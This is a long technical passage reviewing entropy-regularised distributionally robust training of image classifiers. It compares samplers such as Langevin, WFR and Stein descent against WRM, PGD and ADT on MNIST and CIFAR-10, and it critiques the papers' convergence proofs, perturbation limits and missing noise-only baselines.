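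The kernel k is large for nearby copies and small for distant ones, and its gradient is taken at xⱼ. The first part of the sum moves the copies towards the peaks of q\*, and the second pushes neighbouring copies apart. A single copy has no neighbours, so it climbs to a peak, as in WRM.

Rejection sampling first uses WRM's search to find the peak of the penalised loss. It then draws candidates from a Gaussian centred on the peak, with variance λε/(λ − K), where K is the bound on the loss's curvature. It accepts each candidate with a probability that corrects for the difference between the Gaussian and q\*. The method requires K to be known and λ to be larger than K.

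The average number of candidates per accepted sample is at most ((λ + K)/(λ − K))^(d/2), where d is the number of pixels or features. For λ = 20 and d = 512, this bound is about 13 if K = 0.1 and about 10¹¹ if K = 1. Choosing λ = K·d keeps the bound low in any dimension, but Xu and Zhu concede that such a large penalty leaves the samples very close to the originals and gives little robustness.

*Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method for sampling from a continuous worst-case distribution, without an entropy term. The method trains a sequence of neural networks that together transform the data distribution into its Wasserstein worst case. The networks map each image to a single point and also work on new images without a fresh search. Xu and colleagues considered Sinkhorn DRO better suited to low-dimensional problems because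 its solutions rely on a smoothing kernel around each data point. That objection applies more to the dual method, which searches for the worst case using random draws from the kernel, than to Langevin sampling, which follows the gradient.

### Toy problems

Xu and Zhu first tried the samplers on small problems with biased training data. In one, a small network had to separate points inside a circle from points outside it, but the training set left out a quarter of the plane. With λ = 0.4 and ε = 0.075, WFR learned the boundary closest to the circle. WRM's boundary was much too large, plain Langevin sampling fell between WRM and WFR, and the dual method also did worse than WFR. With 2,000 training points, all the boundaries were nearly circular, though WFR's was still the closest.

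The second problem used two interlocking half-moons, with 180 training points from one class and 20 from the other. WRM failed to separate even the training points. The dual method separated the dense regions but deviated from the ideal boundary elsewhere, while Langevin sampling and WFR followed it closely.

To study the samplers alone, Xu and Zhu then ran them for 300 steps against a network with fixed weights. WRM's points hardly moved, while the Langevin, WFR and Stein copies crossed the decision boundary. The Stein copies' progress depended on how widely they were spread at the start. Because the network had ReLU units, no finite K exists, so the guarantees for WRM and rejection sampling do not apply.

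The methods differed less on a regression problem with a single uncertain number. The dual method's test loss rose faster than that of the other robust methods as the test data moved away from the training data, but WFR was only slightly better than Langevin sampling and WRM.

These problems show that noise can help when the inner search has many peaks or starts in a flat region. They provide little evidence about accuracy curves because the test data differed from the training data through missing groups or a general shift, rather than through an attack on each point.

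### The CIFAR-10 experiment

For the test against attacks, Xu and Zhu used features instead of pixels, as Wang and colleagues had done. They turned each CIFAR-10 image into 512 features with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. A standard ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so they presumably reduced the number or used a smaller network. Xu and Zhu trained a multi-class logistic regression on the features for 10 passes through the data, with λ = 20. The methods with an inner search took 100 steps of size 0.01.

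The attack was PGD in the ℓ2 norm, again on the features. Its size r ran from 0 to 0.08 times the average norm of the test features. Xu and Zhu plotted the error rate against r at several entropy levels, with these results:

| Method | Intended loss | Robustness to PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin | Sinkhorn | High at every ε |
| WFR | Sinkhorn | High at every ε |
| Dual | Sinkhorn | Close to Langevin at ε = 0.1, close to plain training at ε = 0.001 |
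| Stein | Sinkhorn | Nearly the same as WRM |
| Rejection | Sinkhorn | Almost the same as plain training |
| WRM | Wasserstein | Better than plain training |

### Separating the loss from the solver

Five of these methods are meant to minimise the same Sinkhorn loss, so their curves would coincide at each ε if they all did so accurately. But the protection they give ranges from almost none to the best in the experiment, which means most of the variation comes from the solvers. A researcher who tried only rejection sampling might have concluded that the Sinkhorn loss does not work.

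The dual method's decline comes from the shortage of useful copies described earlier. If the loss has a slope of 3 at an image, the centre of the worst-case cloud is 3/20 = 0.15 from the image. This distance is about half a standard deviation of the noise at ε = 0.1, but nearly five standard deviations at ε = 0.001.

Stein descent failed in a different way. Xu and Zhu suggest that the repulsion between so few copies was too weak to keep them apart. The copies bunched together near a peak, which turned the method into WRM. Xu and Zhu saw the same bunching when they plotted the copies' paths on the half-moons.

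The paper attributes rejection sampling's poor result to a loss that is not smooth. That may be right for the ReLU network, but the loss of a logistic regression is smooth in its features. The number of candidates needed in 512 dimensions is a more likely obstacle. Even this doesn't fully explain the result, because the method starts by finding WRM's point, and Gaussian noise around that point should give at least some of WRM's robustness. Its curve is almost identical to that of plain training, which suggests a fault in the implementation, perhaps a fallback to the original features when the sampler accepts no candidate.

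The comparison between Langevin sampling and WRM comes closest to testing the loss itself. At λ = 20, the penalised loss has a single peak if the classifier's weights stay moderate, and 100 steps are plenty to reach it, so both solvers should be accurate. At ε = 0.001, the noise changes the gap between two class scores by only about 0.03 times the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The Sinkhorn and Wasserstein losses are then almost equal, so the Langevin and WRM curves should be too.

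Xu and Zhu argue that even here the noise stops the samples from collapsing to a single point, so Langevin training doesn't simply become WRM. The samples do remain distinct, but they are so tightly clustered that they give nearly the same training gradient as their centre. A large gap between Langevin sampling and WRM at this setting would need another explanation, such as differences in tuning.

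The loss could make a difference at ε = 0.1, where its entropy term is about a hundred times larger than at ε = 0.001. But λε is then 2, so the dual method gives a copy whose loss is higher by 1 only 1.6 times the weight. The dual method is therefore close to plain training on noisy features, yet it was about as robust as Langevin sampling. Noise alone may well account for much of the robustness at this setting, but Xu and Zhu did not include a noise-only baseline. At ε = 0.001, there is too little noise to do this, so the protection must come mainly from moving the features towards a higher loss, which WRM also does.

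### The dispute over the convergence proof

The first version of the paper included a theorem that training with Langevin sampling can reduce the gradient of the training loss to size δ in on the order of δ⁻⁴ Langevin steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This total comes from δ⁻² updates of θ, each with about δ⁻² Langevin steps. In December 2025, Wang objected that the proof used a constant step size for θ, which leaves an error that never vanishes.

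The problem comes from the randomness of the updates. Let s be the step size for θ, N the number of updates and σ² the variance of the gradient estimate. Leaving out constants, the standard bound on the average squared gradient is

(initial loss − lowest loss)/(sN) + (sampling bias)² + s·σ²

More updates shrink the first term, and longer Langevin runs shrink the second. The third shrinks only if s or σ² does, regardless of how long training lasts. Reducing s in proportion to 1/√N makes the third term shrink as N grows, but N must then grow as δ⁻⁴. With δ⁻² Langevin steps per update, the total computation is on the order of δ⁻⁶, so halving δ multiplies it by 64, compared with 16 in the original theorem.

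In the latest version, Xu and Zhu accept Wang's objection. Their step size now shrinks as the number of updates grows, and the complexity is of order δ⁻⁶, the same as in Wang's analysis of a similar algorithm. The correction does not change the CIFAR-10 feature results, which did not depend on the theorem. The new version also adds tests that train whole networks, a LeNet-5 on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

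Wang also objects that Xu and Zhu assume a bound on the variance of the gradient at the approximate samples. Wang assumes this bound only at exact samples from q\*, and calls that the weaker condition. But Wang's assumptions are no weaker in this respect, because the proof also assumes that the gradient with respect to θ never exceeds a fixed length, which bounds the variance at any sample.

The procedure in both analyses takes a lot of computation, because with 100 Langevin steps per update, each copy needs 100 gradients with respect to its features before it contributes one gradient for θ. Wang's alternative keeps the copies of every training image in memory. Each time an image appears in training, its copies take one Langevin step from their last positions, and the method updates θ using a running average of the gradients. The copies lag behind q\* because θ has changed since their last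 step, but they can catch up if θ changes slowly.

The proof for this version assumes infinitely many copies per image. It bounds the required computation at order δ⁻⁶·n/b, where n is the number of training images and b is the number that move at each update. The bound is therefore no better than the slower procedure's, although each update takes much less computation.

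## How the amount of entropy changes robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images

Most of the Sinkhorn experiments described so far attacked image features, and the LeNet tests on MNIST pixels used only one value of the entropy weight ε. In December 2025, Wang trained convolutional networks on whole MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with ε from 0.001 to 1, then attacked the pixels. The experiment is small, but it shows how ε changes the accuracy curve.

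### One noisy step per visit

Wang trained the networks with the single-loop algorithm outlined earlier, which keeps each image's copies in memory. In full, it works as follows:

1. Before training, draw one or more noisy copies of each image x from N(x, εI) and store them.
2. For each update, pick b training images at random and move their copies by one Langevin step, using the current network. Leave all other copies where they are.
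3. Average the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to θ over the chosen images' copies, and call the result v.
4. Blend v into a running average, v̄ ← (1 − β)v̄ + βv, and move θ a small step against v̄.

Storing the copies takes little space, about 0.6 gigabytes for one copy of every CIFAR-10 training image. But each copy takes only about one step per pass through the data, or about 30 steps in 30 passes.

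The noise is at full strength from the start, but the shift towards a higher loss builds up gradually. On average, each step moves a copy a fraction τ of the remaining distance to the centre of the worst-case cloud. With τ = 0.1, the copies cover 96% of the distance in 30 passes, but with τ = 0.01 they cover only 26%. In that case, the network would spend much of its training on images that are noisy but barely adversarial.

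The noise also changes slowly. With τ = 0.01, a copy keeps 99% of its random displacement from one visit to the next, so the network trains on almost the same noisy image each time. It could memorise that image instead of learning to ignore noise.

### The convergence theorem

According to the paper's introduction, the single-loop algorithm needs on the order of δ⁻⁴ updates to reduce the gradient to size δ, but the theorem gives the δ⁻⁶·n/b reported earlier, where n is the number of training images. The higher power comes from the step sizes. The proof requires τ to shrink as δ² so that the copies follow the Langevin path closely. It also requires θ to move more slowly than the copies by a further factor of order δ²·b/n. The step size for θ is therefore of order δ⁴·b/n, and dividing 1/δ² by this step size gives the theorem's number of updates.

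Wang calls δ⁻⁶·n/b the total computation, but in the proof it is a number of updates. Each update processes b images, so the number of gradients is of order δ⁻⁶·n for any batch size. The bound for running the sampler from scratch at every update does not grow with n, which is 60,000 for MNIST, so the single-loop algorithm is slower according to these bounds. Wang suspects that its bound is too high, partly because the proof is conservative about how far the copies lag behind.

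The proof assumes that the loss is smooth in both the pixels and the weights, and that one log-Sobolev constant α holds for every image throughout training. The proof also uses an infinite number of copies, but Wang reports that training still converged with the finite number used in the experiments.

The number of updates also grows as 1/α². Wang used λ = 20 to illustrate the perturbed images. With that λ and a loss that varies by at most 2, the earlier bound on α makes 1/α² greater than 10³⁰ at ε = 0.01, a setting that worked on CIFAR-10.

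### The experiment

Wang trained the WRM experiment's MNIST network, which has three convolutional layers with ELUs, separately with the Wasserstein and Sinkhorn losses. Wang reports tuning the regularisation to keep the ℓ2 change to the training images within 4% of the mean image norm. The test attack was ℓ2 PGD, with its size also given as a fraction of the mean norm.

The paper does not state the range of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, the sizes are as follows:

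| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ℓ2 norm of an image | 9.2 | about 30 |
| Training change at 4% of the norm | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| End of the attack axis, as a fraction of the norm | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| End of the attack axis, as r | 3.5 | 5.4 |

On MNIST, the Sinkhorn networks made fewer errors than the Wasserstein network at every attack size. The network trained with ε = 0.1 was the most accurate under small attacks, while the network trained with ε = 1 was the most accurate under large ones. On CIFAR-10, even the network trained with ε = 0.01 did better than the Wasserstein network, but training failed with ε = 1. Accuracy on clean images fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes, and the plot omits that network.

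Wang plots these results as error curves, without a table. The error axis for CIFAR-10 starts at 20%, which suggests that none of the plotted networks classified more than 80% of clean images correctly. The usual ℓ2 test size on CIFAR-10, r = 0.5, is about 0.017 on Wang's scale, and the first marked size after zero is 0.02, so nearly all of the plot covers attacks larger than the standard ones.

### How far the noise moves an image

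Where the loss is flat, the worst-case density is a Gaussian around the image, with variance ε in each of the d pixel values. The squared distance from the image to a copy is a sum of d terms that average ε, so a typical copy lies √(εd) away. With hundreds or thousands of pixel values, nearly every copy lies close to that distance. With d = 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and pixels from 0 to 1, the distances are:

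| ε | MNIST distance | Share of mean norm | CIFAR-10 distance | Share of mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 10% | 1.8 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 30% | 5.5 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 96% | 17.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 28 | 304% | 55 | 185% |

At ε = 1, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has nearly twice the L2 norm of the image. The standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value equals the full range from black to white, while the pixel values typically vary by about a quarter of that range. This is consistent with Wang's explanation that the perturbation left no meaningful features for the network to learn.

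Results from ordinary training on noisy images also show that strong noise hurts performance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained a much larger CIFAR-10 network on noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 (ε = 0.0225). The network fitted 99.9% of the training images but classified only 77.5% of test images correctly under the same noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) compared standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 (ε = 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25). The weakest noise gave the lowest loss on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the strongest raised the loss, especially when much of the training set was noisy. In Wang's algorithm every training image is noisy, and ε = 1 gives a standard deviation of 1, twice that of the strongest noise in that comparison.

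Training succeeded on MNIST even though, at ε = 1, the noise is three times as long as the image, a higher ratio than on CIFAR-10. In any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 1, while a typical digit has a length of 9.2, so a filter shaped like the digit can still detect it. Digits of one class have similar shapes, so a few such filters work for many of them. Photographs of cats or ships don't share a simple template, so a network has to rely on edges and textures that the noise drowns out.

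### The 4% limit

A limit of 4% is hard to reconcile with these distances. On MNIST it allows a change of 0.37, but the noise alone is 0.89 at the smallest ε in the experiment and 8.9 at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10 it allows a change of 1.2, but the noise is 1.8 at the smallest ε. ε would have to be below about 0.0002 on MNIST and 0.0005 on CIFAR-10 for the noise to stay within the limit.

Tuning λ does not help, because it leaves the noise unchanged. Downward curvature in the loss can narrow the cloud of samples, but at ε = 0.1 on MNIST the curvature would have to be about 575 times λ in nearly every direction, which is implausible.

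One possible explanation is that the samplers were still far from their target. This would require the code to differ from the published algorithm, which starts the copies at the full noise distance. If the copies instead started at the original images and took tiny steps, they could have stayed close to those images. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the number of steps multiplied by τ would have to stay below about 0.0009. A single step with τ = 0.01 would move a copy by about 1.25, more than three times the distance allowed.

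The pixels may also have been on a different scale. If they ran from 0 to 255, the mean norm would be about 2,350 on MNIST and 7,600 on CIFAR-10, and even the noise at ε = 1 would be close to 1% of it. All the settings would then meet the 4% limit, but the noise at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of one brightness step, too little to stop a network from learning. A 4% change wouldn't stop it either, since on CIFAR-10 that is about five or six brightness steps per value. So whatever the scale, the failure at ε = 1 and the 4% limit can't both hold for the same run unless something else broke the training.

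A third explanation is that the 4% sets a transport penalty rather than a limit on how far images can move. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, whose set-up Wang follows, uses C₂ for the mean norm and sets the transport penalty to 0.04 times C₂. Wang uses C₂ for 0.04 times the mean norm and describes it as a bound on the change to the images. If Wang mistook the penalty for a bound, the distances in the table above could be correct, and nothing ensured that the Wasserstein and Sinkhorn networks trained on changes of similar size.

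Even a true limit on total movement would not make the comparison fair, because WRM uses all its movement to raise the loss, while a Sinkhorn copy uses most of it for noise. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.0004, the noise alone would move a copy by 1.11, and the limit is 1.2. Since squared distances add, that would leave room for a shift of about 0.46.

### Could noise alone explain the gain?

For a classifier with a flat decision boundary, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines how far the boundary is from the image. Ford and colleagues write this distance as −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At an error rate of 1%, the distance is 2.33σ. Neural networks have curved boundaries, but the ones Ford and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly stayed close to this rule.

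Training on noise pushes the boundary outwards until errors under that noise become rare. If a network reaches a 1% error rate, the rule gives a boundary distance of 0.23 for ε = 0.01, 0.74 for ε = 0.1 and 2.33 for ε = 1. On MNIST, the last two are 8% and 25% of the mean norm, well within the plotted range. If the Wasserstein network trained on changes of 4%, those changes measured only 0.37. Noise training with ε = 0.1 or 1 could therefore beat it without any adversarial search. Noise could also make the two curves cross, since ε = 1 pushes the boundary furthest but should reduce accuracy on clean digits the most.

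With λ = 20 and ε = 1, the loss would change the noise only slightly. For an image where the loss has a slope of 2, the worst-case distribution shifts by 0.1 towards higher loss, which is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation in that direction.

On CIFAR-10, noise is a less likely explanation for the gain at ε = 0.01. The rule gives a distance of 0.23, less than 1% of the mean norm and a fifth of the change of 1.2 that the Wasserstein network supposedly trained on. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give a bound that shows how little random copies reveal about larger attacks. If a flat boundary lies at distance a and noise is uniform in a ball of radius R, the share of noisy copies that cross it is at most

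½ · (1 − a²/R²)^(d/2)

If the boundary is a = 0.5 from an image and the noise distance is R = 5.5, roughly its value at ε = 0.01, fewer than two noisy copies in a million would cross the boundary. In 100 passes over the 50,000 training images, with fresh noise each time, that is fewer than ten copies. Noise this weak should do little to move a boundary that is already 0.5 away.

Experiments differ on how much noise improves robustness. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to gradient attacks, but less than adversarial training did. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) likewise reports a small gain from noise alone, and a much larger one when noise is combined with label smoothing, which trains the network to give less confident outputs. Sutton and colleagues found that even large random perturbations in training did little to protect CIFAR-10 classifiers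 from attack, and greatly reduced their accuracy. They measured the share of images for which an attack succeeded, which may hide an increase in the perturbation size needed for success. These results don't establish how much noise would protect Wang's small MNIST network.

A direct control would remove the loss gradient from the Langevin step. The copies of each image would then drift randomly around it, with the same spread, slow changes and amount of training. Any gap between the accuracy curves with and without the gradient at a given ε would come from the search for higher loss.

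 The gap will probably be small on MNIST at ε = 1 and larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01.

A second control would draw new noise each time an image is visited, as ordinary noise training does, to test whether the slowly changing copies limit the network's performance. Such noise baselines are common elsewhere. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) includes one alongside ℓ2 adversarial training and notes that noise training minimises the average loss over a sphere around each image, not the worst-case loss.

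*Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021) trains CIFAR-10 networks over a suitable range of noise levels, with standard deviations from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. It clips the noisy pixels to between 0 and 1. At the top of the range, ε = 1, clipping reduces the typical distance between a mid-grey image and its noisy version from 55 to about 24. The control and the Sinkhorn runs would have to handle clipping the same way.

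The Wasserstein network also needs a fairer test at large r. Wang attacked MNIST networks with changes of up to 38% of the mean norm, more than nine times the stated training limit. Training Wasserstein networks with several smaller values of λ, which allow larger changes to the training images, would show whether ε = 1 does better at large r because of its entropy or because its training images were changed more.

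## Divergence regularisation inside a fixed perturbation ball

Sinkhorn training uses a spread of altered copies of each image, with no limit on their distance from the original. PGD training limits that distance but uses only one altered copy. In *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024), Wang, Gao and Xie combine the limit with the spread. Every copy must stay within a distance ρ of its original, and the objective penalises the attacker for concentrating the copies. Here ρ is the limit during training, and r is still the size of the test attack.

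### From the worst point to a weighted average

For each training image x, the attacker chooses a density q of altered copies x′ inside the ball of radius ρ, so as to maximise

E_q[ L(θ, x′, y) ] − η · D_f(q ‖ ν)

Here ν is uniform noise in the ball, and η is the weight on the divergence (in earlier sections η was a step size or a dual variable). Moving a copy by up to ρ incurs no penalty, whereas the Sinkhorn penalty applies to any movement. At η = 0 the attacker puts all the probability on the worst point in the ball, which gives the loss PGD training tries to minimise.

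With the KL divergence, the same steps as in Sinkhorn training give a worst-case density proportional to exp(L/η) inside the ball and zero outside it. The training loss for one image is

η · log E_ν[ exp( L(θ, x′, y)/η ) ]

This is the Sinkhorn dual with η in place of λε and uniform noise in place of Gaussian noise. It approaches the average loss in the ball as η increases and the highest loss as η decreases. Wang, Gao and Xie estimate it with the same multilevel method.

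### Which copies get the weight

Other divergences produce different worst-case distributions. The quadratic choice, f(t) = (t² − 1)/2, is equivalent to half the χ² divergence, so the weights again rise linearly with the loss above a cut-off μ, which depends on η, and are zero below it. The indicator choice makes f zero up to t = 1/α and infinite beyond it. No copy's weight can then rise by more than a factor of 1/α, so the attacker spreads the weight evenly over the worst fraction α of the ball, and η has no effect.

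Suppose that five random copies have losses of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. With η = 0.5 for the entropic (KL) and quadratic choices and α = 0.4 for the indicator, their weights are:

| Copy's loss | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic | 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% | 64% |
| Quadratic | 0% | 0% | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| Indicator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

*Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* shows the same pattern for a one-dimensional loss with many peaks between −5 and 5. As η falls, the entropic density concentrates around the highest peak but stays above zero elsewhere. The quadratic density covers only a small part of the interval, and its peak grows more slowly, which makes it numerically more stable at small η. However, it requires a one-dimensional search for μ for each image.

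As η goes to zero, the entropic and quadratic losses both approach the highest loss in the ball, whereas the indicator loss does so only if α shrinks. When η is large, the weights stay nearly equal and only the curvature of f at 1 matters. The entropic and quadratic losses are then almost the same, because both functions have f″(1) = 1.

The paper also considers f(t) = |t − 1| and f(t) = max(0, t − 1), but rejects both because they give equal weights to the copies they keep. However, its densities for these two choices integrate to less than one, and the missing mass belongs at the point with the highest loss. Both choices therefore mix uniform noise with a worst-case point, which makes them closer to PGD training than the paper suggests.

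### A linear loss in one dimension

The effect of η is easiest to see for an image with a single pixel and a loss that rises at a constant slope g. Let the change t be uniform between −ρ and ρ, and write u = gρ/η. The mean exponential is then

E[exp(gt/η)] = (e^u − e^(−u))/(2u) = sinh(u)/u

so the training loss exceeds the clean loss by η · log(sinh(u)/u).

When u is large, sinh(u) is close to e^u/2 and the excess is close to gρ, the most that any change within ρ could add. When u is small, sinh(u)/u is close to 1 + u²/6 and the excess is close to g²ρ²/(6η). For g = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the most the attacker could add is 0.2:

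| η | u | Excess loss | Average move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.194 | 0.0995 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.163 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.060 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

The two extremes also weight images differently. Images A and B from earlier have slopes of 0.4 and 2. B's excess is five times A's at small η, but 25 times A's at large η, where the excess grows with the square of the slope. WRM's loss also grows with the square of the slope, by g²/(2λ), so at large η the hard limit acts like a soft transport penalty with λ = 3η/ρ².

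Wang, Gao and Xie prove a general version for smooth losses as ρ and η both shrink to zero. If ρ/η grows without limit, training approaches ordinary training plus ρ times the average length of the loss gradient, measured in the dual norm (ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ ball, ℓ2 for an ℓ2 ball). If ρ/η goes to zero, the extra term becomes

ρ²/(2η · f″(1)) · E[ Var(∇ₓL · b) ]

where b is a random point in the unit ball and the variance is over b. If ρ/η settles at a constant, the extra term lies between these two.

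The theorem allows an error that is small compared with ρ. When ρ/η goes to zero, the variance term is also small compared with ρ, so the theorem would still hold with that term set to zero. The proof supports a stronger claim when η is small, that the error is small even compared with the variance term. This is because treating the loss as linear introduces an error of order ρ², while the variance term is of order ρ²/η. When η is near 1, the two are of similar size, so the argument fails and the curvature of the loss matters as much as its slope.

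### Images need a much smaller η

In an ℓ2 ball with many dimensions, uniform noise hardly moves an image along the gradient. The average squared length of a random point in the unit ball is d/(d + 2), and symmetry divides this equally among d directions. The variance along any one direction is therefore 1/(d + 2), and the penalty at large η is

ρ²‖g‖²/(2η(d + 2))

When d = 1, this equals the g²ρ²/(6η) found above. The standard deviation along the gradient is only 3.6% of ρ on MNIST (d = 784) and 1.8% on CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072).

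The exponential weights have to overcome this concentration. The density of copies at a distance sρ along the gradient is proportional to (1 − s²)^((d−1)/2) · exp(s‖g‖ρ/η). It peaks halfway to the edge, at s = ½, when ‖g‖ρ/η equals 2(d − 1)/3, which is 522 on MNIST and 2,047 on CIFAR-10. In one dimension, a ratio of about 1.8 moves the average halfway to the edge. The same ratio of ρ to η therefore produces a gradient-norm penalty in a toy problem but a weak variance penalty on images.

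In an ℓ∞ ball, the pixels vary independently, so the one-dimensional formula applies to each pixel, with uᵢ = gᵢρ/η, and the excess losses add up. If a gradient of length 2 is spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each pixel has a slope of 0.07. With ρ = 0.45, η must fall to about 0.018 before the average pixel moves halfway to its limit. The corresponding value of η for an ℓ2 ball with the same ρ and gradient is about 0.0017.

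An η this small solves the problem in theory, but random copies then miss the worst-case region, as in Sinkhorn training with a small ε. Among 128 copies drawn from an ℓ2 ball on MNIST, the one furthest along the gradient is typically about 9% of the way to the edge in that direction, and no weighting of the copies can get further. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* proves a δ⁻⁴ rate for smooth, non-convex losses, the same as for multilevel Sinkhorn training, but the constants in the proof contain e^(4B/η), where B is the highest possible loss. With B = 2, this factor is about 7,000 at η = 0.9 and about 10¹⁹³ at η = 0.018.

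At large η, most of the effect comes from the noise itself. To second order, with σ² for the noise variance in each direction and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the excess loss is

(σ²/2) · ( trace(H) + ‖g‖²/η )

Ordinary training on noisy images already produces the first term. For a two-class linear classifier that assigns probability p to the correct class, the trace is p/(1 − p) times ‖g‖². Once p reaches 0.99, the second term at η = 0.9 adds only about 1% to the first. The second term matters mainly for images whose correct class still has a low probability.

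### Tests on digits, clothes and Japanese characters

Wang, Gao and Xie tested the entropic loss on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They compared it with ordinary training, training on images altered by one gradient step, and training on images altered by 15 steps. They used the network from the WRM experiment and trained it for 30 passes through the data. All the robust methods used ρ = 0.45, and the entropic loss used η = 0.9 and at most 128 copies per estimate.

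The paper tests each method against 15-step PGD and uniform noise, both in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. It plots errors against perturbation size divided by the average image norm, but gives no numerical error rates. Every method made more errors as the perturbations grew. The entropic loss gave the fewest errors on all three datasets, and Wang, Gao and Xie report that it did especially well against large perturbations.

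They set η to twice ρ because a constant ratio should give a penalty between the two extremes. In 784 dimensions, however, this ratio is far out on the variance side. What the networks trained on then depends on the norm of the training ball, which the description of the experiment leaves out. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the two possibilities are very different:

| Training ball, ρ = 0.45 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
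|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise per pixel | 0.016 | 0.26 |
| Typical ℓ2 distance of a copy | 0.45 | 7.3 |
| Average move along the gradient, if ‖g‖ = 2 | 0.0006 | 0.15 |

With an ℓ2 ball, the noise is about four brightness levels per pixel, and the loss weights barely change it. Training on this noise should produce nearly the same network as ordinary training, so it is hard to see how it could beat training on 15-step attacks with the same ρ.

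An ℓ∞ ball fits the results better. Its noise has a variance of about 0.07 per pixel, close to the ε = 0.1 that worked well in Wang's later MNIST experiment. An ℓ∞ ball would also handicap the other methods, because an attacker with ρ = 0.45 can turn most of a digit grey and training on such images may fail. Much of the advantage could then come from noise that leaves the digits readable. The paper has no noise-only baseline to test this.

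*Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* instead attributes the advantage at large sizes to the linear approximation that gradient-step methods substitute for the loss. This approximation becomes inaccurate far from the image, while the entropic loss uses the true loss at every random copy. The objection is fair for a single step but weaker for 15 steps, because each step uses a new gradient. Random copies also explore 784 dimensions poorly.

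The test attack may also have been too short. The step size was 0.1. If each ℓ2 step had that length, 15 steps could move an image by at most 1.5, or about 16% of the average norm of an MNIST image. For larger perturbations, the ℓ2 curves would then understate the damage a longer attack could do.

### Learning the noise distribution

Two groups had used entropy in this way by 2020. In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) trained on samples from a distribution that favours high-loss points close to each training image. They reported robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that matched or exceeded that of several existing methods.

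A few months earlier, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, had trained a model of the noise itself. Their method, ADT, looks for the distribution p of changes δ in an ℓ∞ ball that maximises

E_p[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + η · H(p)

H is the entropy, and η is the weight that Dong and colleagues call λ. The entropy of a distribution on the ball equals a constant minus its KL divergence from uniform noise, so this objective is the same as the entropic one above. If p could take any shape, both methods would have the same worst-case distribution. Dong and colleagues describe ADT as essentially different from DRO because ADT finds a distribution around each image rather than modelling a change in the whole dataset. That difference disappears when the limit applies to each image separately, as it does here.

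The real difference is in the search. ADT can move its noise towards a higher loss by following the gradient, so it does not depend on lucky draws. Dong and colleagues tried three versions:

- **Explicit.** Each pixel's change is ρ · tanh(v), where v is Gaussian, so it can never exceed ρ. For every image, the program adjusts the mean and spread of v over seven gradient steps, with five samples per step. This takes about five times as long as PGD training.
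- **Generated.** A second network looks at the image and the loss gradients and outputs the means and spreads directly. It trains alongside the classifier.
- **Implicit.** The second network also receives random numbers and outputs the change itself. The distribution can then take more complicated shapes, but its entropy has no exact formula, so training uses a lower bound.

The classifiers were large WideResNets, trained and tested with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. In the table, "attacked" is the percentage of test images that survived every white-box attack in the evaluation, including FGSM, PGD with up to 100 steps and MIM:

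| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | SVHN clean | SVHN attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91 | 48.26 | 61.45 | 24.49 | 95.07 | 73.38 |
| ADT, explicit | 86.89 | 50.56 | 62.70 | 27.13 | 95.70 | 75.55 |
| ADT, generated | 87.82 | 50.04 | 62.84 | 26.87 | 95.67 | 75.00 |
| ADT, implicit | 88.00 | 49.81 | 64.07 | 26.80 | 95.62 | 74.13 |

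All three versions of ADT are more robust than PGD training and lose almost no clean accuracy. The implicit version is more flexible, but this does not make it more robust than the others. ADT also improves TRADES, raising accuracy under the combined attacks from 52.64% to between 53.66% and 54.21% on CIFAR-10 with β = 6.

Some of the gain over PGD training depends on how well the PGD network was trained. Under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the explicit version led by 2.3 points in the main experiment. When both methods used a larger network, early stopping and a better weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the lead fell to 0.8 points (55.01% against 54.20%). Each dataset has results at only one perturbation size, so it is unclear whether learned noise changes how accuracy varies with perturbation size.

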